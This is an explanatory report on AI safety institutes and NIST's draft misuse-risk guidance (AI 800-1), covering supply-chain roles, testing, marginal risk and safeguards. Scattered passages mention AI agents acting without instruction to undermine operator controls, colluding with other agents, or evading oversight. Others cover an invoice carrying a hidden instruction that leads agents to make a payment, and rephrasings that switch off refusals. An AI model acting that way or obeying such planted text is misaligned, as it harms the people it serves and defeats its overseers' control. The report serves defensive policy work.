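# Guidance from AI safety institutes to developers, deployers and third-party evaluators

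## What are AI safety institutes, and what kind of guidance do they issue?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and develops methods and guidance for managing their risks. The United Kingdom launched the first one in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. By November 2024, nine countries and the European Union had formed an international network of these institutes. The institutes publish guidance for organisations that build, use or test AI, and almost all of it is voluntary.

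The guidance mostly addresses developers, deployers and third-party evaluators. A developer trains a model and is the first to make it available to others, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. A deployer puts an AI system into use for its staff, its customers or the public, as a bank does when it adds a chatbot to its website. A third-party evaluator is separate from the developer, tests a model or system and reports what it finds. One company can fill several of these roles, and the supply chain includes other actors, such as firms that modify someone else's model.

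### Why governments set them up

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that founded the UK institute, identifies a gap in what governments knew. Only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced AI systems, mostly inside the leading AI companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. Developers did their own safety research but had no common standard for its quality or consistency.

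None of this shows that the outside tester has to be a state body. The government's main argument for one was national security, because some tests require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. This argument is strong for questions such as whether a model helps someone build a chemical weapon. It is weaker for the rest of the institute's original programme, which included biased outputs, psychological harm and effects on democracy, because a university could study those without secret information. For these topics, the case for a public body rests on the government's other argument, that an evaluator should be independent of commercial pressures.

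The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that ministers had announced in April 2023 with £100 million of funding. The institute's initial functions were to evaluate advanced systems, to carry out and support safety research, and to pass information, on a voluntary basis, between companies, governments, researchers and the public.

*Our First Year*, by Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, reports that staff evaluated 16 models that year using a combination of methods. Automated benchmarks test a model with hundreds of questions to gauge its abilities quickly. In red teaming, experts on a particular threat work through scenarios with the model in depth. In human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, people such as novices or computer science students use AI on a potentially harmful task, and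 researchers measure whether it improves their performance. The combination matters because a model might answer exam questions about biology very well and still give a novice little practical help.

### What the institutes are called now

On 14 February 2025, the British body changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, but kept the abbreviation UK AISI.

The American institute has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national standards agency. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced a plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In an opinion piece of 4 June 2025, Carvao (2025) dated the announcement to the previous day and saw it as a shift in emphasis from safety to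 secure innovation. The current name appears in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The latest change, the renaming of CAISI, most likely happened between late September and 8 November 2026 as a result of a presidential order. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed the order, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence", on 29 September. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that federal agencies were to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's long-standing topic page on AI, uses the new term and has a revision date of 30 September. By 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an article about concerns over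 the center's independence, said the center had used the CAISI name "until recently".

"US AISI", "CAISI" and "CAISSI" all refer to the same US institution in documents from different years. Canada's institute also uses the abbreviation CAISI. The US institution's remit has changed along with its name. NIST describes CAISSI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign AI systems and represents American interests abroad against regulation that the government considers burdensome. The British founding paper listed a much wider range of harms and did not give its institute a comparable diplomatic role.

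### The Network and its members' powers

Governments announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and its members first met that November in San Francisco. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members' bodies, which Ilott and Leung call "AISI equivalents", differ a good deal in form. For example, a university hosts Singapore's institute, while Japan's and South Korea's sit within public technology and research agencies.

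They differ most in legal power. The EU's member is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It can demand information from those developers, evaluate their models and fine them.

The other institutes in the Network research, test and advise, and none has comparable powers over developers. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute "is not a regulator" and that its work would depend on companies giving it access to their models. In late 2024 the government was planning to give the institute a legal basis in an Act of Parliament. In the United States, NIST is itself a non-regulatory agency, and CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships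 With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering testing before and after a model's release.

### The forms that guidance takes

Institutes publish some guidance as drafts so that companies, researchers and the public can object before the text is final. NIST released one such draft under the US AISI name in January 2025. It was the second public draft of guidelines on managing misuse risk, the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. A draft shows what an institute is likely to recommend, but its wording can change, so anyone who relies on it, for example in a contract, needs to cite the version.

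Best-practice documents collect methods that experienced practitioners recommend. The Network has published a list of key practices for measuring AI systems, which NIST announced as key practices "and open questions". Evaluation is a young field, and listing unsolved problems alongside the recommendations helps readers judge how far to trust the recommendations.

Testing guides are narrower and more practical. For example, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) explains how to plan simulated attacks on an AI system, carry them out and report the results.

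Institutes also release open-source tools, which anyone can examine, use and change. UK AISI's main example is Inspect, a platform for running evaluations. According to Ilott and Leung, other governments and some leading developers were using it by November 2024, and the institute was adding dozens of ready-made tests. Such tools can shape practice more than a document does, because a team that adopts Inspect also adopts its way of setting up tasks and scoring answers, even if nobody on the team has read a guideline.

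Incident practices cover what to do when something goes wrong. CAISSI produced *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* with the National Security Agency's Super Intelligence Security Center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal civilian cyber defence agency. ExecutiveGov reported that it contains ten voluntary practices in five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The practices apply when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence) acts without instruction and undermines its operator's controls.

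### Guidance, standards, codes and laws

All of these count as guidance because an institute can write, revise and withdraw the text on its own authority. Technical standards, by contrast, come from recognised standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which develop them through a formal process of consensus among experts and national members. Their requirements are usually specific enough for an outsider to check whether an organisation meets them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, contains requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. Like guidance, standards are normally voluntary.

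A code of practice is a set of commitments that organisations in a field can adopt. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is the main example here. Developers choose whether to sign it, and signatories can use it to show that they meet duties under the AI Act. The Act is a law, so it binds the organisations within its scope whether or not they agree, and it carries penalties.

A document can move between these categories. Two companies can write an institute's voluntary guideline into a contract, which makes it binding on both, and a legislature can refer to a standard in a law. CAISI's remit includes both writing guidelines and helping industry develop voluntary standards, so a recommendation might well start as a guideline and become a standard. It is therefore useful to check who issued a document and whether a law or contract requires anyone to follow it, since the word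 "standards" in an institute's name doesn't establish either.

### Testing, auditing, certification and accreditation

People often use these four words loosely, and a buyer who confuses them can pay for the wrong thing. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. It hires a laboratory, which sends the chatbot 300 requests designed to draw out dangerous advice about doses, then counts the dangerous answers. This is testing, which produces evidence about how the chatbot behaves.

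The chain also hires an auditor, who compares what the chain does with what it has promised to do. The chain's policy requires staff to retest the chatbot after every update and to log each failure. The auditor reads the logs, interviews the staff and finds that nobody retested the chatbot after two of the updates. Some audits include tests of the model, but this one does not.

Once the chain has fixed the problem, it applies to a certification body for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The body checks the chain against each requirement and then issues a certification, a formal statement that the chain meets the standard.

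An accreditation body examines whether the laboratory is competent to run such tests, and whether the certification body is competent to issue such certificates, and formally recognises those that are. NIST has run an accreditation programme for laboratories in many fields for decades. For the pharmacy chain, accreditation would be evidence that the people it hired are competent, but not direct evidence about its chatbot.

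None of the four can replace another. The chain could hold a valid certificate while its chatbot gives dangerous advice, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI and sets no maximum rate of wrong answers. A customer also cannot infer from a good test result that the chain will test the next version.

### Why an institute's test does not certify a model as safe

UK AISI and CAISSI act as testing laboratories when they evaluate models. The UK government said in 2023 that evaluations were not pass/fail tests, and that the institute would not designate any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. Ilott and Leung likewise write that the tests "are not 'government safety certificates.'"

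There are good reasons for this. A certificate needs a requirement to certify against, and governments have not agreed on one for a safe model. At the Seoul summit, 28 international partners agreed that advanced models should not have certain capabilities without appropriate safeguards, and named helping with chemical and biological weapons and evading human oversight. Six months later, Ilott and Leung still described the specific thresholds as work in progress.

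Even with a threshold, a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose none of the pharmacy laboratory's 300 requests drew out a dangerous answer. If the true failure rate were 1%, a run of 300 successes would still occur about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05). So the laboratory can say with 95% confidence only that the chatbot fails on fewer than about 1% of requests like these. At 100,000 such requests a year, the chatbot could still give nearly 1,000 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, but someone who wants to misuse a system will look for requests that the testers did not think of.

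Capability tests are lopsided in the same way. If a model completes a cyberattack in a test, the evaluator knows that it can, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or may just need a better prompt or better tools. The UK government acknowledged this in the institute's founding paper, which listed underestimating systems' capabilities among the problems the institute might research.

A test result also applies only to the version and set-up that the institute tested. A developer may later change the model or its safeguards, and a deployer may connect it to tools and data that the testers did not have. Outsiders cannot always tell how much a test covered, because institutes withhold some results that contain sensitive material.

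UK AISI provides early warning rather than certification. Its evidence helps companies decide about a release and governments decide whether to step in. This is useful, but it relies on somebody with the power to act. In the EU, the AI Office works inside the body that holds such powers over developers. UK AISI and CAISI can report a danger to the company and to ministers or officials, but have no authority of their own to stop a release.

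## How is responsibility divided along the AI supply chain?

An AI model usually passes through several organisations before it reaches the people who use it. One company trains the model, another rents out the computers it runs on, a third may retrain it for a particular purpose, and a fourth may sell an application built on it. If a customer uses the application to commit a crime, each company holds part of the evidence and could have prevented part of the harm.

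The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) sets out what each of these organisations can do. It is the second public draft of the guidelines known as NIST AI 800-1. A dual-use foundation model here is a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public safety, or could easily be modified to do so. Most of the draft consists of seven objectives for developers, but its third section covers eight other groups.

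### The eight groups and their tasks

The middle column below summarises that section. The right-hand column is an inference from each group's place in the chain.

| Group | What the draft suggests | What it can see or change that others cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Compute providers | Secure the sites and systems that hold models; agree with developers how much security the risk calls for | Controls the machines on which others train and run models |
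| Model hosting platforms | Set terms of service that reduce misuse; monitor for it and report evidence | Sees many developers' models side by side, including altered copies, and can remove them |
| Downstream adapters, application developers and deployers | Start from the developer's information, then manage the risks of their own product | Knows the intended users and purpose; can change the safeguards around the model |
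| Distribution platforms, such as app stores | Set terms of service; add safeguards where users run models directly; monitor and report | Sees complaints about an application from all its customers and can withdraw it from sale |
| Third-party evaluators and auditors | Test models, check developers' practices and help define standards for both | Can compare several developers and has less stake in the result |
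| Academics and external researchers | Develop safeguards, measurement methods and better risk management | Can study and publish on problems that no company has a commercial reason to examine |
| Government agencies | Study sensitive risks in classified settings, enforce the law, share information and strengthen society's defences | Holds secret intelligence and can prosecute |
| Users and the public | Report misuse and model flaws to companies, incident databases or the police | Often meets the failure or the harm first |

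The draft says all these groups "should" put appropriate processes in place, but it describes the specific steps as things they "can" do. It does not rank the groups or say who must act if another fails to, so a company cannot use the section to work out who would be to blame for an incident.

### Compute providers, hosts and distributors

Compute providers, such as cloud companies, are mainly responsible for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model where the developer can't monitor it and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends measures such as protection against the removal of large amounts of data, limits on which staff can access the weights, and controls that require two people to act together. These measures do little to protect a model whose developer has already published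 the weights.

The section does not recommend that compute providers monitor how their customers use models. But a cloud company may also sell access to a model through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. The second draft counts this as a distribution channel, and it advises developers to ask such channels to monitor for misuse and share information about that monitoring. The first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), stated more directly that a cloud partner that leads a model's deployment has "expanded opportunities and responsibilities". The second draft states only in general terms that developers may share responsibility with downstream actors.

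Hosting platforms let people publish and download models. One of them, Hugging Face (2024), describes itself as the most widely used platform for sharing machine learning systems. If someone uploads a copy of a well-known model and advertises that it no longer refuses anything, the host can notice and remove it. But the host cannot see what people do with copies they have already downloaded. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, suggested in its comments on the second draft that hosts could also set norms for how developers document what they do to manage misuse, as hosts have already done for model cards, which describe a system. This seems practical because developers who want an audience need the host, so they have a reason to follow its conventions.

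Distribution platforms include app stores and also websites, such as social networks, that host a model's output but not the model itself. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP, 2024) argued that many of the best defences belong at these sites, where an attacker has to act in the open. They proposed that developers give social networks a private tool for detecting watermarks (hidden marks in a model's text) to help them find bots. They conceded that a sophisticated attacker could avoid detection by using a model with published weights, but they expected the tool to catch attackers with fewer resources.

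Monitoring can intrude on the privacy of ordinary users, who often type sensitive things into a chatbot. The second draft tells developers to protect users' privacy, and suggests a cheap automated scan first, with people reviewing what it flags. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted firmer wording that rules out indiscriminate access to conversations. It pointed to techniques that show a developer only anonymous, aggregated material. These can reveal a pattern of misuse, but a company still needs some way to identify an offender's account if it wants to close it.

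### Researchers and users

Outside researchers can find flaws that a developer missed, but they may break its terms of service. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore recommends that developers publish a safe harbour policy, a promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the developer's rules for disclosing flaws. It also recommends that developers pay bounties for flaws and consider giving vetted researchers models with fewer safeguards.

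In comments on the first draft, researchers at Stanford's AI institute supported the safe harbour but wanted more detail (Stanford HAI, 2024). They asked that researchers be able to appeal when a developer accuses them of breaking its terms, and that developers state what evidence is enough to show good faith. The second draft's recommendations include neither point. A developer's safe harbour also covers only part of the supply chain, because the developer can promise not to sue over its own model but not on behalf of the company whose application the researcher is testing.

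Users have the simplest task, which is to report incidents of misuse and flaws that might lead to them, such as a phrase that reliably switches off a model's refusals. The draft asks developers to set up formal processes for handling concerns promptly, and to share verified incidents in a standard format with incident databases and other developers. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) recommended reporting security incidents as well as confirmed misuse. That would cover, for example, stolen model weights that no one has yet used to cause harm.

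### An open model, from release to misuse

Suppose a developer trains an image model, tests it and publishes the weights. An adapter retrains the model to make better portraits, unintentionally weakening its refusals, and uploads the new version to a hosting platform. Another company builds a photo-editing application on that version and sells it through an app store. A customer uses the application to make fake sexual images of a colleague, then posts them on a social network.

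The colleague will probably notice first, or the social network will if other users complain. The application company might see the requests in its logs, unless the software runs entirely on the customer's phone. The app store may have a few complaints from other victims. The host can see how many people downloaded the adapted model but not what they made with it, and the original developer sees nothing unless somebody tells it.

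The power to act is just as divided. The social network can delete the images, and the application company can block such requests. The app store can withdraw the application, the host can remove the adapted model, and the police can investigate the customer. The developer can warn others and build stronger safeguards into its next model, but it cannot recall the weights. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that options for reversing a release are "severely limited" once weights are widely available.

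To work together, these people need to share information in both directions. The developer needs to tell the adapter and the application company what it tested, which safeguards retraining can weaken and what they should check before launch. After the incident, a report has to go back up the chain, with each party adding what it knows. The social network has the images but may not know which application made them. The application company knows which version of the model it uses, and the host may know which original model that version came from. If any of them doesn't pass this on, the developer may never learn how easily its model's refusals can be removed.

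The draft asks developers to tell downstream companies what steps to take and to maintain a way for people to report misuse of published model weights. It also suggests that developers work with model hosts to counter versions intended to increase misuse. But it does not appoint anyone to coordinate the parties, and the Center for AI Policy had to ask which documents developers should share beyond their public reports.

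If the developer had kept the weights and offered the model only through an API, it could have monitored requests itself and cut off the application company. It would still have needed that company's help to identify the customer.

### Should the first developer carry the most?

The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives three reasons for focusing on the organisation that first develops a model. The developer knows most about the model's design, training and basic capabilities. It can act early, so one change reduces risk in every later application. It also controls how others first get access to the model.

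Several groups objected that these advantages do not extend to how people use the model. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, pointed out that the same technical task, such as summarising text, can carry very different risks depending on whether the subject is a restaurant's lunch options or threats from a terrorist organisation. It argued that developers cannot foresee every use, and that guidance holding them responsible for all uses would push them to "micromanage" deployers. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, added that measuring and monitoring misuse both depend on who uses a model and for what.

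The lunch example is weaker than it looks because these guidelines concern deliberate misuse, and a bad summary of a terrorist threat is an accident. A better example is a model that finds security holes in software, which can help a bank's engineers repair their systems or help a thief break in. The developer sees similar requests from both, but an application company that sells only to banks can check who its customers are.

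How much this objection matters depends on the type of risk. If a capability is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as detailed help with a biological weapon, it makes sense for the model developer to remove it. One method in the draft is to filter biological sequence data out of the training material, which no application company could do later. If a capability is harmful only in some hands, removing it would also deprive legitimate users, and the company closest to the customer can restrict it more precisely. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for a similar distinction between predictable risks and those that depend on context.

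The institute responded mainly by adding the section on the eight groups. The first draft had named several of them but said that they "are not the focus of this document". NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) announced the new section and other changes made after comments from more than 70 experts, and confirmed that developers remained the main audience. The Center for Democracy & Technology called the result "a marked improvement". The section answers the complaint that other actors were missing, and deployers now have a list of things to do. But it only partly meets the AI Alliance's request for guidance on how to allocate the work of evaluating risks, because deployers still cannot tell which tasks are theirs and which are the developer's.

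### Open release

Critics also argued that the first draft assumed developers keep control of their models. Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* described it as focused on closed developers in large technology companies. The AI Alliance objected to recommendations that developers monitor a model's use or withdraw access, because a developer who has published the weights can do neither. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) feared that the guidance could leave deployers without access to the best open models.

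They were right about monitoring and withdrawal, but this does not show that open developers should do less overall. If a developer loses control of its model at release, its checks before release matter more. The AI Alliance accepted much of this. It said that open developers should attack their own models in tests, train them to behave safely before release, and supply safety tools and guides for deployers. After release, they could collect reports of problematic outputs and pay people to find flaws.

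The second draft contains several provisions that fit open models. It suggests offering a model through an API first, to learn about its effects before publishing the weights. Protection against theft now applies only "if necessary". The institute also stressed marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. This can shift work downstream, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already free to download. In that case, the Princeton CITP researchers suggested helping likely targets defend themselves.

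The AI Alliance later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. But TechFreedom had also asked NIST, in *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*, to sort the practices by type of release, and the main text of the guidance does not do this, so developers of open models must still decide for themselves which practices they can carry out.

### Systems of several agents

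Responsibility is harder to divide for AI agents, because the model may be only one component of what causes the harm. The Princeton CITP researchers contrasted a model that writes about hacking with an agent that finds a weakness, adapts to the defences and completes an attack in several steps. They also argued that better software around the model, or more computing power while the agent runs, might add as much offensive ability as a new generation of model. If so, a developer could test its model carefully and still underestimate what someone else will build with it.

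The second draft partly addresses this by recommending that models be tested with tools and supporting software, and again as part of a larger system. That works for a single agent that the tester can build in advance, but less well for agents from different companies that first interact after deployment. For example, a criminal could hide an instruction in an invoice. One company's agent reads it and passes a request to a supplier's agent, which asks a bank's agent to make a payment. Each company logs its own step, which may look normal.

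The Center for Data Innovation warned in 2024 that misuse could cascade through networks of AI agents. The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 does not include these networks in its list of key challenges, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) asked for them to be added. The Institute argued that agents will make liability harder to assign, because each automated decision weakens the link between what a deployer intended and what happens. It also asked that the guidelines treat a model as a possible insider threat, since an agent with legitimate access might drift from its task or collude with other agents. This goes beyond the deliberate misuse that the guidelines cover.

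NIST later addressed the subject separately in a request for information on securing AI agent systems. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments filed in March 2026. The request covered hidden instructions like the one in the invoice, and harm from models that nobody has tampered with. It gathered opinions but assigned no tasks, so it did not settle which company should watch over a chain of agents.

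## What are model developers told to do about misuse?

NIST AI 800-1 gives developers seven objectives, which range from early planning for a model to public reporting after its release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested 20 practices for meeting them and, for each practice, listed records a developer could keep as evidence of its work. A developer can choose other practices, but the institute suggested keeping similar records and explaining why the alternative works at least as well.

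The table lists the main records. The institute did not link every objective to a decision, so the right-hand column gives the decision that each record would most naturally inform.

| Objective | Main records | Decision they support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse | A list of who might misuse the model and how, with a risk assessment for each case | Whether to build the model as planned, and what to test for |
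| 2. Plan to manage it | Planned safeguards, the reasons they should be enough, and next steps if they are not | How much time, money and staff to set aside |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | Security measures and the results of simulated break-ins | Whether to continue developing a model that must stay secret |
| 4. Measure the risk | Tests, results and methods in enough detail to repeat; each red team's goal, skills, time and access | Which safeguards the model needs |
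| 5. Mitigate the risk before deployment | Safeguards, evidence that they work, and the basis for accepting the remaining risk | Whether to release, restrict or delay |
| 6. Monitor and respond | Monitoring methods, staff roles in an incident, and policies for reporting flaws | When to strengthen safeguards or withdraw access |
| 7. Disclose practices | A public transparency report and a list of who received further details | What deployers and other outsiders can check or rely on |

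### Did NIST ever finish the document?

NIST AI 800-1 is still a draft, as far as NIST's public pages show. The institute released the second version on 15 January 2025, and NIST took comments until 15 March. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the web page that lists the document, was revised on 17 January 2025 and still labels it "Second Public Draft". The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, a policy tracker entry, ends with the close of the comment period. ExecutiveGov's later report on NIST's plans for a series of AI security guides still includes "Draft NIST AI 800-1" among the source documents.

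NIST has since turned to other documents in the same series. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. NIST's news page also lists AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluations, and AI 800-4, on monitoring systems after deployment, but its recent items include no final version of AI 800-1. None of the three newer documents replaces AI 800-1, because each covers only one part of the work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may add a part on misuse and malfunction to its general guidance on incident response, which would overlap with only the sixth of AI 800-1's seven objectives.

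The guidance is a second public draft. Its comment period has closed, and NIST has not publicly finalised, withdrawn or replaced it. Part of its original basis was Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked five days after the draft came out. CAISI could still finish the guidance, since it retains the remit to write guidelines.

### Identifying misuse before training

The first objective applies before the developer has a model to test. The developer forecasts what its model will be able to do by looking at similar models that people already use, which the institute calls proxy models. It finds out how often people misuse those models, how much the models help with harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. If a weaker model already causes a problem, the developer should prioritize testing for it. If the forecast is very uncertain, the developer should consider testing more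 often during training and planning for more safeguards.

It then writes threat profiles. Each profile describes someone who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that person would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the harm that would follow. One capability can appear in several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a foreign government might both use a model to find flaws in software, but for different purposes and with different resources.

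Finally, the developer estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. The institute also suggests comparing past estimates for proxy models with what later happened. A developer that has overestimated or underestimated risks before can then correct for it.

### Marginal risk

For each of these harms, the developer estimates the marginal risk, meaning what its model adds to what people can already do. Fake restaurant reviews illustrate the reasoning, though they are far less serious than anything the draft is about. The numbers in this example are invented.

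Suppose restaurant owners in one city use free writing tools to submit 50,000 fake reviews a year to a review site. The site's filter catches 80% of them, so 10,000 appear. A developer is about to release a model that writes more varied prose and expects the filter to catch only 78% of that model's reviews. If every owner switched to the new model, 11,000 fake reviews would appear.

The marginal risk is 1,000 fake reviews a year. The developer would find 50,000 dishonest requests in its logs, and all 11,000 published fakes would come from its model, but 10,000 fakes would have appeared without it. If the developer blocked every such request, the owners would go back to their old tools and the site would have only 1,000 fewer fakes. The developer can weigh this benefit against the safeguard's drawbacks, such as refusing honest owners who want help replying to a real customer.

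The number of people who misuse a model can matter more than the quality of its output. Suppose the old tools are awkward to install and the new model is easy to use, so more owners try it and submissions rise to 80,000. The filter still catches 78%, but 17,600 fakes now appear and the marginal risk is 7,600. A developer that tested only how well its model writes would miss most of the increase. The institute therefore asks developers to consider cost, scale and the number of possible offenders as well as the model's ability.

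Marginal risk has a weakness, though, because the baseline includes existing models. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each model raises the number of published fakes by 10%. Each company can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the total rises from 10,000 to about 16,100. The institute tells developers to update their estimates as conditions change, which keeps the baseline current but doesn't address this gradual increase. Someone would have to measure the total, which no single developer has a strong reason to do.

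### Planning and protecting the model

For the second objective, the developer matches each worrying capability with safeguards that should be enough to manage it. It also writes down its evidence, the resources it will need and how it will decide about release. The plan should include concrete steps to take if later tests show that the safeguards are inadequate. Settling these steps early helps because a company that has already spent its budget and announced a launch date will find it harder to admit that it needs more time.

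The third objective applies only to models whose theft would increase the risk of misuse. The developer considers who might want to steal the model, including its own staff, and may hire specialists to attempt a break-in. Security controls on the weights address only theft, which is a form of unauthorised access. The institute distinguishes this from unauthorised use, in which a customer with a legitimate account tricks the model into breaking its rules.

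The draft's firmest recommendation concerns model theft, and it is the only one in the seven objectives that includes halting development. A developer that relies on secrecy to manage misuse should develop the model only once it has reduced the risk of theft enough. If it learns that the risk has increased, it should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control.

### Measuring the risk

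The developer tests the model during training, after training and again once it is part of a product. The institute suggests starting with quick automated tests. If the model clearly can't do the relevant tasks, the developer may be able to stop there. If the result is unclear or worrying, the developer moves on to slower and more realistic tests.

The institute recommends that testers avoid underestimating a model by using capability elicitation, which means improving the prompts, adding software tools or training the model further until it performs as well as it can. If a criminal could put more effort into this than the testers did, the developer should allow for the difference when interpreting the results. Testers should also check whether the test questions were in the training data, because a model that has memorised the answers will look more capable than it is.

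Capability tests show what a model can do, while red teaming of safeguards shows whether someone can get the model to do it despite the developer's precautions. The developer should give the red team a clear goal, a measure of success and an incentive to succeed. It should choose people with relevant expertise and no reason to want the safeguards to pass, and tell them at least as much about the model as an attacker could find out. Testing the model with and without its safeguards shows how much difference they make.

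A red team often has to attempt a substitute task because the real one would be dangerous or illegal. The institute recommends that the substitute be at least as easy as the real task. If a skilled team fails at an easier task, an attacker will probably fail at the real one, but the developer learns very little if the team fails at a harder task. A red team may also have only three weeks when an attacker could have a year. To compensate, the developer can give the team extra access to the model or split the task into smaller pieces.

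The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) asked for more help interpreting results, including clearer statements of the uncertainty that substitute tasks introduce. Under the second draft, developers should record each test's limitations and how it relates to the misuse that concerns them. But the objectives don't explain how to turn a score into a level of risk, so two careful developers could interpret the same score differently.

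### Mitigating the risk before release

Under the fifth objective, which covers the release itself, a developer should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. The draft's examples include training a model to refuse harmful requests, making it forget dangerous information, blocking suspicious requests with a separate filter and limiting risky features to trusted users. The institute warns that these safeguards vary widely in effectiveness and that some reduce privacy or transparency or hinder outside research.

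Developers usually combine several of these safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence-in-depth and says it limits the damage when one safeguard fails. How much it helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same requests. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter catches 90% of the rest. Then 1% get through. But if a rewording that gets past the model usually gets past the filter too, the filter might catch only 30% of the rest, and 7% of all harmful requests would get through. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this, so a red team needs to attack them together.

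The developer then assesses the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If it is too high, the developer can add safeguards, spend longer measuring the risk, release the model to fewer people or delay the release. The institute also suggests a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after a release. In the restaurant example, a developer willing to accept 1,000 extra fake reviews a year should be uneasy about an estimate of 950, and might wait until better safeguards bring the estimate down to 500. The margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain.

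Two long appendices apply the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse. In these areas, some of the best protections are outside the model. The institute suggests that developers support order screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. Screening can stop a dangerous order whether or not the customer used AI. For cyber risks, a developer can give security professionals early access to a model so that they can fix vulnerabilities before its wider release. These steps also reduce the harm from other developers' models, including those with no safeguards.

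### Monitoring and disclosure

After release, the developer should look for misuse and respond to it. The institute recommends testing the monitoring system from time to time, for example by having a red team try to misuse the model unnoticed. Without such tests, the developer can't tell whether a month without alerts means that nobody misused the model or that the system missed the misuse. The developer should also decide in advance who is responsible for responding, and consider holding drills. If it has published the weights, it needs a plan that does not depend on cutting off access.

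The institute recommends that companies keep a summary, for internal use only, of possible weaknesses in their tests, safeguards and procedures, and of any errors in what they have told the public. Without one, new staff may rely on a test that their predecessors already distrusted. A company might still hesitate to write a document that could embarrass it if leaked.

The seventh objective is disclosure. Developers should publish a transparency report regularly, for instance with each major version of a model. It should cover the tests and their results, the safeguards, relevant information about the training data, and how the company makes release decisions. Developers can leave out details that would help an attacker, and can share the most sensitive material only with national security authorities.

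The institute also recommends reporting misuse after release, which the Center for Data Innovation had called for in 2024. However, each developer defines which events it will report. If one company counts every blocked scam and another counts only confirmed harm, the first will look worse even if its model is safer. Comparisons between companies would need a shared definition, which the objectives do not provide. (Incidents during training and testing, when no customer is involved, are the subject of separate federal guidance that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes.)

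### Seven difficulties

The U.S. AI Safety Institute was candid about the limits of its advice and listed seven difficulties:

1. People can use a general-purpose model in far more ways than its developer can foresee.
2. The model is only one cause of harm. An offender may also need materials, equipment or a way to reach victims, and existing controls on these may matter more than the model.
3. Developers cannot reliably predict dangerous capabilities from a model's size, training data or computing power.
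4. Testers struggle to imitate real attackers, who may have more time, money or specialist knowledge. Some realistic tests would also be dangerous or unethical.
5. Test results may not carry over to real conditions, or even to a similar task.
6. Some risks require rare expertise, and those who have the relevant information may guard it closely.
7. Safeguards are often brittle, and few methods exist for checking whether they are good enough. A model that refuses a request may comply when someone rephrases it or adds some text.

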